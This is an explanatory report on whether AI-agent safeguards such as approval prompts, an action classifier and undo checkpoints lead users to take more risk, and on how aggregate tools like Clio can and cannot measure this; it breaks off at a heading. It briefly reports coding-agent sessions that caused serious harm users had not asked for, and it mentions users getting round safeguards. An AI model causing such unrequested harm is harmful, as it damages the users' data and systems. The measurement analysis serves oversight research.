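# Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Analysis of AI Agent Use and Its Limits for Detecting Risk Compensation

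## Risk compensation by agent users and the data that could show it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages, often over many steps. Developers add safeguards, which are product features that prevent or undo harmful actions. Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel better protected. A programmer who knows there is an undo button may give the agent a job they would otherwise have done themselves, or may stop watching while it works. If enough users do this, part of the safeguard's benefit disappears.

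Developers hold detailed records of how people use agents but publish little in raw form. They run software over the conversations and release grouped counts, short summaries or statistics with deliberately added random noise. Whether these releases could be used to detect risk compensation depends on which details remain after grouping. Economists have debated the same effect among drivers for fifty years, and much of what they learned about evidence also applies to agents.

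### The idea's origin in car safety

US regulations of 1966 required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) compared the devices' potential to save lives with the actual highway death rate and found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said that, other things equal, the rules led to more accidents, the accidents tended to do less harm, and the number of driver deaths did not change.

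Economics explains risk compensation as a trade-off between goals, such as a driver's wish to arrive both quickly and unhurt. A seat belt reduces the expected harm from driving fast, so some drivers give up part of the added safety to drive faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, modeled this choice formally for airbags and concluded that theory cannot predict the outcome. A driver may keep all of the added safety, lose all of it by driving faster, or even end up less safe than before.

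Measurements of the effect have disagreed ever since. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but it appeared to be much smaller than the devices' engineering effect. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, linked laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt to a 5 to 9% fall in deaths among vehicle occupants, and most of their models showed little sign of riskier driving. Peltzman has since called the 1975 seat-belt research "primitive" and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in each case.

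Risk compensation may offset only part of the gain from a safety measure. Risk homeostasis is the stronger theory that people cancel the whole gain, adjusting their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to a level they prefer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping and COVID-19, found compensation that was at best partial.

### Agent safeguards and cheap recovery

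Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all the common kinds of safeguard. An approval prompt asks for the user's consent before the agent runs a command. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, for example by restricting its ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An action classifier automatically checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Code's classifier, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An undo function restores an earlier state after something has gone wrong.

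Users can also turn the prompts off. Auto-approve is any setting under which the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the wish to turn prompts off to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve.

Risk compensation seems most likely with an undo function, because it makes mistakes easier to reverse. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code in September 2025, under the name checkpoints, it promoted the feature by telling users that they could now "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Checkpoints save the state of the code before each change the agent makes, so the user can go back. They do not cover bash commands, which an agent can use to delete files or alter a database, and a user who forgets this has less protection than they think.

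*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) makes a related argument about developers. If an agent can automatically reverse its errors, its developer may let it act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, because asking for confirmation annoys people and failures have minor consequences. Economists call this moral hazard, where someone protected from a loss has less reason to avoid it. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and note that they have not measured it in working systems. Users face much the same incentive, but a user whose database the agent deletes bears the loss personally, which ought to make them more cautious than the developer.

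### Offset, and an example

Offset is the share of a safeguard's expected harm reduction that is lost because users change their behaviour:

offset = (observed harm − harm expected with unchanged behaviour) ÷ (harm before − harm expected with unchanged behaviour)

Suppose people run 1,000,000 agent sessions a week. In 4% of them the user delegates a high-consequence action, such as a change to a live database, and 1% of those 40,000 sessions cause harm, which makes 400 incidents a week. The developer then adds an undo feature that halves the harm rate to 0.5%. If users behave as before, incidents should fall to 200. Suppose instead that users feel safer and the risky share rises to 6%. Now 60,000 risky sessions at 0.5% produce 300 incidents, and the offset, the fraction of the expected reduction that is lost, is (300 − 200) ÷ (400 − 200), or 50%. If the risky share reaches 8%, there are 400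 incidents again and the offset is 100%. Above 8%, there is more harm than before the feature was added.

How much a given change in behaviour matters depends on how good the safeguard is. Let *e* be the fraction of harm that the safeguard removes when behaviour stays the same, and *g* the fractional growth in risky delegation. The number of sessions, the original risky share and the original harm rate all cancel, which leaves:

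offset = *g* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

In the example, *e* and *g* are both 0.5, so the offset is 50%. If the safeguard removed 90% of harm, the same growth in risky delegation would offset less than 6% of the benefit. If it removed only 10%, the offset would be 450%, and users would have been safer without the safeguard.

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred if users had not changed their behaviour, so it has to be estimated from a test or a model. Anthropic ran one such test for its classifier, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and missed 910, while the classifier blocked 89% and missed 116. Dangerous commands would therefore have to become nearly eight times as common to cancel the gain. That multiple is probably too high, because the testers worked in an artificial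 environment with nothing of their own to lose, and users working on their own projects may catch more.

The undo example also assumes that the feature works as well on the new risky sessions as on the old ones. Claude Code's checkpoints cannot reverse some commands. If all 20,000 extra sessions involve such commands, they cause harm at the old rate of 1%, which adds 200 incidents to the 200 expected. The offset is then already 100% at a risky share of 6%.

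### Five questions about offset

Usage records are grouped into sessions, each a continuous piece of work between a user and an agent. A session consists of turns, and a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. A repeated cross-section is a new sample of sessions drawn each month, with no link between one person's records, while a panel follows the same people from month to month. To establish offset, the analyst must answer five questions, each of which requires a different kind of data.

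1. Did risky delegation rise overall? This takes a population share: the percentage of sessions with a high-consequence action, before and after the safeguard arrived. A repeated cross-section is enough. A bare count would mislead, because a growing product collects more risky sessions even if nobody's habits change.

2. Did the same people change? This takes linked records of one person, in other words a panel. The risky share in the example would also rise from 4% to 6% if every existing user stayed at 4% and newcomers, who delegate risky actions in 10% of their sessions, came to account for a third of the total. Without links, an analyst can at most put bounds on how many individuals changed.

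3. Do less supervision and riskier tasks occur together? This takes a joint table, which counts sessions by both features at once. If 20% of sessions run on auto-approve and 6% involve a risky action, the overlap could be anything from zero to the full 6%. The same two totals fit users who check every dangerous step and users who check none.

4. Did harm change? This takes an outcome record, meaning some account of what went wrong and how badly. Session logs often end too early for that. If an agent deletes a table that nobody needs until the next quarterly report, the log ends with a satisfied user.

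5. Did the safeguard cause the change? This takes a comparison group: similar people who did not have the safeguard over the same period. New models and new customers arrive alongside new features, and any of them can alter how people delegate.

Changes in who uses agents complicate the study of risk compensation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so samples from the start and end of that period would describe rather different groups of users. Car researchers had the same difficulty, and Winston and colleagues dealt with it by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to switch, so a study of totals could attribute the effects of their caution to the airbag. With the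 records linked, the researchers found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. The evidence on injuries is thin, since the original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and a real benefit could easily go unnoticed.

Self-selection also makes the best harm figures for agents hard to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But auto mode was optional then, and the people who chose it may have differed from other users in skill or type of project. The sample also included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts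 that had opted in to data use, so neither percentage is the rate of harm across all use.

A staggered introduction gives a better comparison. Anderson and colleagues used the fact that US states passed seat-belt laws in different years, so that in any given year the states without a new law indicate what would have happened in the others. The August 2026 change to Claude Code was also staggered. Most non-Enterprise plans received auto mode by default, while Enterprise customers kept it as an option, and Anthropic planned to make it their default about a month later. Large companies are an imperfect match for individual subscribers, but a researcher could compare the change in each group's behavior instead of its level. However, when Anthropic let outside researchers study grouped usage data in 2026, it left out Team, Enterprise and API customers (the API is the interface through which other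 companies build on its models), so the data did not include the comparison group.

### Proxies for risk-taking

Harm is hard to record, so analysts use measurable proxies for risk-taking. The four proxies in the table all come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

| Proxy | What it measures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve rate | Share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking | A new default setting |
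| Interruption rate | Share of turns in which the user stops the agent midway | Closer watching, or an agent that errs more often |
| Turn duration | Time from when the agent starts work until it stops | Faster models shorten it; harder tasks lengthen it |
| Risk score | A model's estimate, from 1 to 10, of how much harm an action could do | Tests and simulations that look like real work |

Run length, risk scores and auto-approval rates don't measure harm. An agent can run for 45 minutes and produce a correct program, or delete the wrong folder in two seconds. A risk score describes what could go wrong, regardless of what happened. It can also be unclear whether a change in one of these proxies reflects less supervision. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often, which may mean that they supervise differently, not less.

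The auto-approve rate is also a weaker measure of trust since August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default and many sessions began running without prompts. Before then, users who stopped getting prompts had usually chosen to, so a rising rate was some evidence of trust. Even the older figures are hard to interpret, because users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, and someone who approves nearly every prompt gives up little supervision by turning prompts off.

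Road researchers have the opposite gap. They learn about crashes from police reports but seldom know how fast people drove. Anderson and colleagues looked for compensation in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A driver's seat belt does not protect cyclists, so if belted drivers became careless, cyclist deaths should rise. Most of their models detected no such rise, although several that weighted states by population did. An equivalent for agents would be harm that a safeguard does not cover. For an undo feature, this could be emails that the agent should not have sent, or data that it destroyed through a command the feature cannot reverse. A rise in such incidents after the feature's release would be stronger evidence of compensation than a rise in any of the four proxies, but a developer needs outcome records to count them.

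### Why developers release aggregates

Developers most often cite privacy as the reason for analysing conversations in aggregate instead of reading them. People tell AI systems about their health, their money and their colleagues, and a coding session can contain passwords. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that turns conversations into grouped counts so that analysts see the groups and not the text. Confidentiality is another reason, since much of what passes through a coding agent belongs to an employer, and some organisations have agreements under which the developer retains nothing. Even without these concerns, there would be too many conversations for people to read, as the first Clio study covered a million.

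Competition probably plays a part too. A rival could learn from full logs which tasks customers pay for and where the product fails. In describing its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a handful of laboratories hold the data on real use, and it kept the right to review the researchers' work for its own confidential information. It also withheld some categories describing how users had got around its safeguards, because publishing them would have helped others do the same.

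Grouping alone does not protect a person whose behaviour is unusual, so developers set an aggregation minimum, the smallest number of users or conversations a group must contain before they release it. Some add further protection. Google's Urania system, for example, uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output. The minimum is most likely to exclude rare combinations, such as risky work without supervision. For example, if 6% of 250,000 sampled sessions involve a risky action and a fifth of those run on auto-approve, 3,000 sessions remain. Dividing them evenly across ten weeks and five types of task leaves 60 in each weekly group. If the minimum is 100 sessions, the developer releases none of these groups.

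## Clio: how Anthropic turns conversations into aggregate counts

Clio uses language models to answer questions about each conversation in a sample. Software then groups similar answers, and analysts see each group's size and a short description. Anthropic published the design and most of the prompts in December 2024, so outsiders can trace how a conversation becomes part of a count. Each step discards information, some of which would help an analyst measure risk compensation.

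### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a column in the live customer database of a small clothing shop, approves every command without comment and leaves satisfied.

That session first has to enter a random sample. Anthropic has drawn samples in two ways. One gives every conversation the same chance of selection. The other picks the model's replies at random and then keeps one per conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to be included. If risky sessions contain twice as many replies as other sessions, a true risky share of 4% would appear as nearly 8% in a sparse sample of replies. An analyst comparing two releases therefore has to check that both used the same method.

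A model then reads the conversation and answers a set of questions about it, called facets. One facet in the 2024 study was "the user's overall request for the assistant", and the prompt instructed Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to answer in at most two sentences without names, places or other proper nouns. The session in the example might become "The user asked for help renaming a column in a production database." This summary leaves out the shop's name. It also leaves out the fact that the user never questioned a command, because no facet covered that.

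Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters, with each summary in exactly one. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Analysts use a larger *k* for larger samples, sometimes in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would reveal how much coordinated abuse could occur before it formed a visible cluster.

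Clio then drops clusters that have too few conversations or too few distinct accounts, so it can drop a cluster of 300 sessions from three heavy users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. In 2024 this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside to help it identify what set the cluster apart. Another model call rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 (it identifies a person or small group) to 5 (it contains nothing specific), and Clio removes those that reveal too much. Anthropic tested Clio's privacy layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with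 about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

In the last step, Claude organises the clusters into a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until a few dozen top-level groups remain.

### Clusters and tallies

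Clio clusters only open-ended facets. For facets with a fixed set of answers or a numeric answer, it tallies the model's answers. A program computes a third type of facet, such as the number of messages a person sent, without using a model.

A study of risk compensation could use all three. A program could read from the log whether a session ran on auto-approve, a multiple-choice facet could record whether the user delegated a high-consequence action, and an open-ended facet could show what those actions were. Clio can also cross-tabulate facets, which is needed to answer the third offset question, whether less supervision and riskier tasks occur together.

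Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, obtained such tables for 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from April and May 2026. The Stanford team wrote 17 facets, and Anthropic ran them. For one facet, the model rated how reversible a task was, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do, then placed the task in one of four tiers. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 12% fell in the highest tier, which covers irreversible work and work with major public, financial or legal consequences. Users took the output without changes in 21% of conversations in the lowest tier and 13% in the highest. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest.

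Chat users seem to have been more careful when more was at stake. The same may not hold for people who delegate actions, because the sample left out Anthropic's agent products. One model also judged both the stakes and the user's engagement from the same transcript, so a long, careful exchange may have made a task look more serious. The data cover a single two-week period, so they can't show whether habits changed after a new safeguard.

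Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling, which makes change over time easier to study. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sudden change in delegation after a safeguard launches should also be visible, but a gradual one would be harder to separate from other trends.

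### What the 2024 tests covered

Anthropic's high accuracy figures for Clio come from tests of how well it sorts conversations by topic. For the main test, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages across 20 known subject categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%.

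Staff also checked real data by hand and judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster. Most faulty summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This weakness would matter for agents, because a session can run to hundreds of steps and a two-sentence summary may omit one careless approval in the middle.

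The models in these tests are now two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the published figures to support clusters that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the 2024 tests did not validate such facets. Deciding whether a user supervised an agent carelessly also requires judging behaviour.

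The 2024 tests came closest to this with a harm rating. Claude scored 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. A high rank correlation means that two raters put conversations in a similar order. It would stay high even if Claude rated nearly everything one point too severely, so it is weak evidence that Claude correctly estimates the share of sessions above a given score.

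Outside researchers have had to validate their own behavioural facets with limited means. Shao and colleagues compared Claude Haiku 4.5's labels with their own on ten conversations per facet from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Accuracy started at 56%, and they revised the prompts until it reached 100% on the same conversations. Even on conversations not used to tune the prompts, ten correct labels out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%.

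WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Anthropic's own traffic. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. These errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot open the conversations to check.

### Anthropic's advice on reading the output

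Much of Anthropic's guidance for the outside teams that used Clio in 2026 covers ways the tool can exaggerate problems.

If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation doesn't support it. Anthropic's example is a facet about the user's attitude to running, where Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still. Similarly, if the facet were "How did the user fail to supervise the agent?", Claude would report a failure in every session, including those of the most careful users. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering. It removed one facet from the results of a team at Oxford because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

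The descriptions can also make conduct sound worse than it was. In the prompt for naming groups of clusters, names that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps safety staff find abuse but exaggerates problems in ordinary conduct. Claude also tends to name an issue even when it is minor. Anthropic mentions correct answers, given without hedging, that were labeled "overconfidence". A user who approves a routine file edit without comment could just as easily end up in a cluster about blind trust in the agent.

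Cluster sizes need similar caution. Two runs on the same data produce different clusterings, partly because Claude words its summaries differently each time. If a "change production databases" cluster has 5,000 sessions in June, and in July the same activity is split between that cluster, with 3,000 sessions, and a new one with 2,000, the count under the June name falls 40% even though users' behavior hasn't changed. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

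Anthropic therefore recommends using categorical facets to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. An offset study would need to follow this advice because the offset formula depends on growth in the risky share, and changes in cluster boundaries could easily produce growth of that size.

### How labelling errors distort offset

Fixed categories do not remove mistakes about individual sessions. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly risky sessions that the model labels risky, and specificity is the share of safe sessions that it labels safe. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the standard relationship between the true share and the share an analyst sees:

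labelled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

In the undo example, the true risky share rose from 4% to 6%. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. These values are realistic, since *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured 0.871 and 0.968 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a different yes-or-no task, judging whether paired items from scientific reviews were similar.

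Before the safeguard, 400 of every 10,000 sessions are risky. The model correctly flags 360 of them and wrongly flags 288 of the 9,600 safe ones, for a total of 648, or 6.5%. Afterwards, 600 are risky. The model correctly flags 540 and wrongly flags 282, for a total of 822, or 8.2%. Risky delegation has grown by 50%, but the labelled share has grown by only 27%, because both totals include nearly the same number of false alarms. When a safeguard removes half of the harm, the offset equals the growth in risky delegation, so an analyst using the labelled share would report an offset of 27% instead of 50%.

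With known error rates, the analyst can reverse the calculation. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, rearranges the same formula:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction returns exactly 4% and 6% when applied to 6.48% and 8.22%. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a smaller sample labelled by hand. Chen and colleagues compared this correction with prediction-powered inference, which measures the average gap between human and model labels in the calibration set and subtracts it from the overall result. Prediction-powered inference gave more precise estimates, but it also needs human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when the model is a poor classifier, because it then divides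 by a number close to zero.

A larger danger for a before-and-after study is that the error rates change between the two periods. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point change in specificity when sensitivity stays at 0.90.

| What changed | True risky share | Labelled share | Apparent offset if the safeguard halves harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 4% → 6% | 6.5% → 8.2% | 27% |
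| Behaviour, and specificity fell to 0.96 | 4% → 6% | 6.5% → 9.2% | 41% |
| Behaviour, and specificity rose to 0.98 | 4% → 6% | 6.5% → 7.3% | 12% |
| Specificity only, which fell to 0.96 | 4% → 4% | 6.5% → 7.4% | 15% |

A one-point fall in specificity adds about one point to the labelled share, half the size of the true effect. In the last row, this fall creates an apparent offset of 15% even though users' behavior did not change. Correcting with the old specificity does not help. In the second row, it would put the new risky share at 7.1% and the offset at 77%.

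Specificity could drift if a developer releases a new agent model in the same month as the safeguard. The new model may describe its actions in different words or take more steps, and each extra step gives the labelling model another chance to raise a false alarm. The safeguard may also leave traces in the log. If the word "restore" appears in every session after an undo feature launches, the labelling model could treat the word as a sign that something went wrong.

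GPT-5.4's specificity of 0.968 was estimated from 94 cases, so its plausible range is about 0.91 to 0.99. To detect a one-point drift, such as from 0.97 to 0.96, with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need people to check roughly 2,600 safe sessions in each period. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the checked cases by the same sampling method as the main study, because a convenience sample may contain easier cases and so give the wrong error rates. WildChat would be a convenience sample. Checking real sessions conflicts with Clio's main promise, stated in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, that employees have no access to raw conversations when they use it for research.

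### What aggregation minimums remove

Even with a perfect classifier, Clio would not reveal rare events. An event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear 2.5 times on average in a sample of 250,000. That is far below a minimum of 50, so no cluster of such events would be published. Anthropic lists this among Clio's fundamental limitations and describes the tool as unsuited to finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

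Clio would also suppress less extreme cases. In the undo example, 1,000,000 sessions produced 400 harmful incidents before the feature existed, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about 100. A sample of the same size taken after the launch would contain about 50 if users had not changed their behaviour, and about 75 if half of the benefit had been lost. With a minimum of 100, Clio would suppress both numbers, and the release would look the same whether the offset was zero or 50%.

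Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release into larger ones, so a few dozen database deletions might be counted in a large cluster with a general name such as "maintain backend systems". For facets with fixed answers, a reader can sometimes work out a suppressed number by subtraction. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic accepts this unless it exposes a person or a small group. But it plans to raise its minimums substantially after a 2026 privacy audit, which will hide more rare events.

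A larger sample would help rare events reach the minimum. At the 2024 price of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, analyzing 5 million would cost about $2,400, and an event that happens once in 100,000 sessions would appear about 50 times. Agent sessions are much longer than the 1,000-token chats used to calculate that price, but the cost would probably still be modest for a large developer.

Labelling errors grow with the sample, however. With a specificity of 0.97, the model would wrongly flag about 150,000 of the 5 million sessions, against 50 real cases. The category would easily pass any minimum, but almost every session in it would be a false positive. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, describes the same problem. At its prevalence of about one in a thousand, anything short of near-perfect specificity yields more false positives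 than true cases. The study therefore narrowed the reports to a group in which about 78% were true cases and applied the correction there. Clio's screening step could do something similar by passing on only sessions that contain, for example, a delete command. A program can search for such commands more reliably than a model can judge carelessness, but the search would miss harm that took another form.

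### The version linked to accounts

Clio's privacy protection depends partly on rules about who may see its results, because Anthropic also runs a version for safety work that omits several of the technical protections. This version has no aggregation minimums or privacy audit, and Anthropic can link its results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see them. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff examined the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Safety runs can also include some traffic from API customers, whom the research studies leave out.

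The safety version could therefore supply much of what the research version lacks. A cluster of three sessions with deleted databases would remain visible, authorised staff could open those sessions to see whether the damage was real, and links to accounts would let them check whether the same people had become less careful. Such a study would still depend on what the logs contain. It would also use a tool for enforcing Anthropic's rules to examine the habits of people who hadn't broken them, and users might reasonably object.

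Research on the same people does not have to expose them, though. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic used privacy-preserving methods to link the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five. It published only grouped results, such as the finding that people who delegated more were more optimistic about their pay. The same approach could compare each person's sessions before and after a safeguard was introduced. If 4% of sessions were risky, a sample of 20 would contain fewer than one risky session on average. That would reveal little about an individual, but data from thousands of people could show whether existing users had changed their behavior.

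Sharing data of that kind with outsiders would require new privacy work. Anthropic considers combining several Clio studies an ineffective way to identify someone, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It has said it would revisit this judgement if it ever supported research that follows people over time.

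## Anthropic's studies of autonomy in Claude Code and on its API

In February 2026 Anthropic used Clio to measure how much freedom people give their agents. It could follow a user's work from start to finish in Claude Code, which it runs itself. On its API, where thousands of customers run agents they designed, it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message.

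All the data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so users who turned off approval prompts had no classifier to check commands instead. Unless they worked in a sandbox, their auto-approved sessions had less protection than their manual ones.

### Longer runs, fewer approvals, more interruptions

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that better models could not be the only cause and that users' growing trust and ambition had probably contributed.

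The 99.9th percentile of turn length can depend on very few people. If heavy users produce 1% of all turns, and one in ten of their turns lasts longer than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes even if everyone else's turns are much shorter. The measured figure fell to about 42 minutes after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suspected that the new users had changed the mix of users, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

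Anthropic also grouped users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% at 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But in the public session logs analyzed in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (about 3%). The balance between the two may therefore depend on whose sessions are sampled.

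### Two explanations for the same figures

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a similar shift in Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature that presents the whole plan for approval before work starts, so that users can judge the strategy instead of each step. People do seem to examine plans more closely, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command.

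Another explanation is risk compensation, in which protection and familiarity lead people to give the agent more freedom than they should. Experience can mislead when accidents are rare. If each session carries a 1-in-500 chance of serious harm, two users in three will get through 200 sessions without any, and many of them may conclude that the danger is negligible. Offset includes only the freedom people grant because of a safeguard, not the freedom they grant after a run of good luck, although the two would look the same in the auto-approve rate.

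The rising interruption rate is the main evidence that experienced users are still watching. But when Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, none of the published categories described a user stopping a dangerous action. In 32% of the interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the other published categories cover users who already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The published list is incomplete, and some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

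Two experiments suggest that users pay less attention to an agent's work than their approvals or interruptions imply. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent and chosen between two options, they would have matched its favourite about half the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing was not necessarily a mistake.

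The other experiment is Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, whose attention fell as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports Anthropic's view that fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, but only because the approval prompts provided so little oversight to begin with.

The two explanations lead to different expectations on each of the five offset questions.

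| Offset question | If supervision only changes form | If users compensate for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Did risky delegation rise overall? | It may rise as users learn what the agent can do | It rises after the safeguard arrives |
| Did the same people change? | Each person approves less and intervenes more | Each person hands over riskier work than before |
| Do less supervision and riskier tasks occur together? | Users keep watching risky work, whatever their approval setting | Risky work moves into sessions that nobody watches |
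| Did harm change? | It falls by as much as the safeguard allows | It falls by less, or rises |
| Did the safeguard cause the change? | No, people without it change in the same way | Yes, people without it change less |

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The experience curves compare different people rather than following the same people over time. They include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least 34 a week, or about five a day. Someone who joined in mid-November needed about 55 a week. The right-hand end of the curves therefore includes only unusually heavy users, while the left-hand end includes nearly everyone who tried the product.

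Suppose that 90% of new accounts belong to casual users, who auto-approve 18% of their sessions and stop using Claude Code before their 200th. The other 10% belong to heavy users, who auto-approve 42% of sessions from their first day. The overall rate early in the curve is 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 42%, or about 20%. At 750 sessions only the heavy users remain, and the rate is 42%. These rates match Anthropic's figures, although no user in the example has changed their habits. If casual users leave gradually, the curve also rises gradually, so its smooth shape doesn't prove that trust is growing.

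Experience is also correlated with calendar time. A user's 750th session can only fall late in the study period, while first sessions fall throughout it. If everybody auto-approved more in January than in October, perhaps because the models had improved, auto-approval would rise with experience even if experience had no effect.

Anthropic could largely settle whether users auto-approve more as they gain experience with data it already holds, because it can link a Claude Code user's sessions. It could take only the accounts that reached 750 sessions and plot their auto-approve rate from the beginning. A starting rate near 20% would mean the same people changed their behavior, while one near 40% would mean the published curve mostly reflects which users kept using Claude Code. The new plot would also be an aggregate, so it would reveal no more about any one person than the published curve does.

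Even a corrected curve would reveal little about the effect of safeguards. Its first accounts date from the month Anthropic introduced checkpoints, which let users undo the agent's file edits, so nearly everyone in the data had them for almost the whole period and there is no earlier group for comparison. The interruption curve has the same problems, and Anthropic gives other reasons it might rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving actions one at a time.

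### Why API calls cannot be joined into sessions

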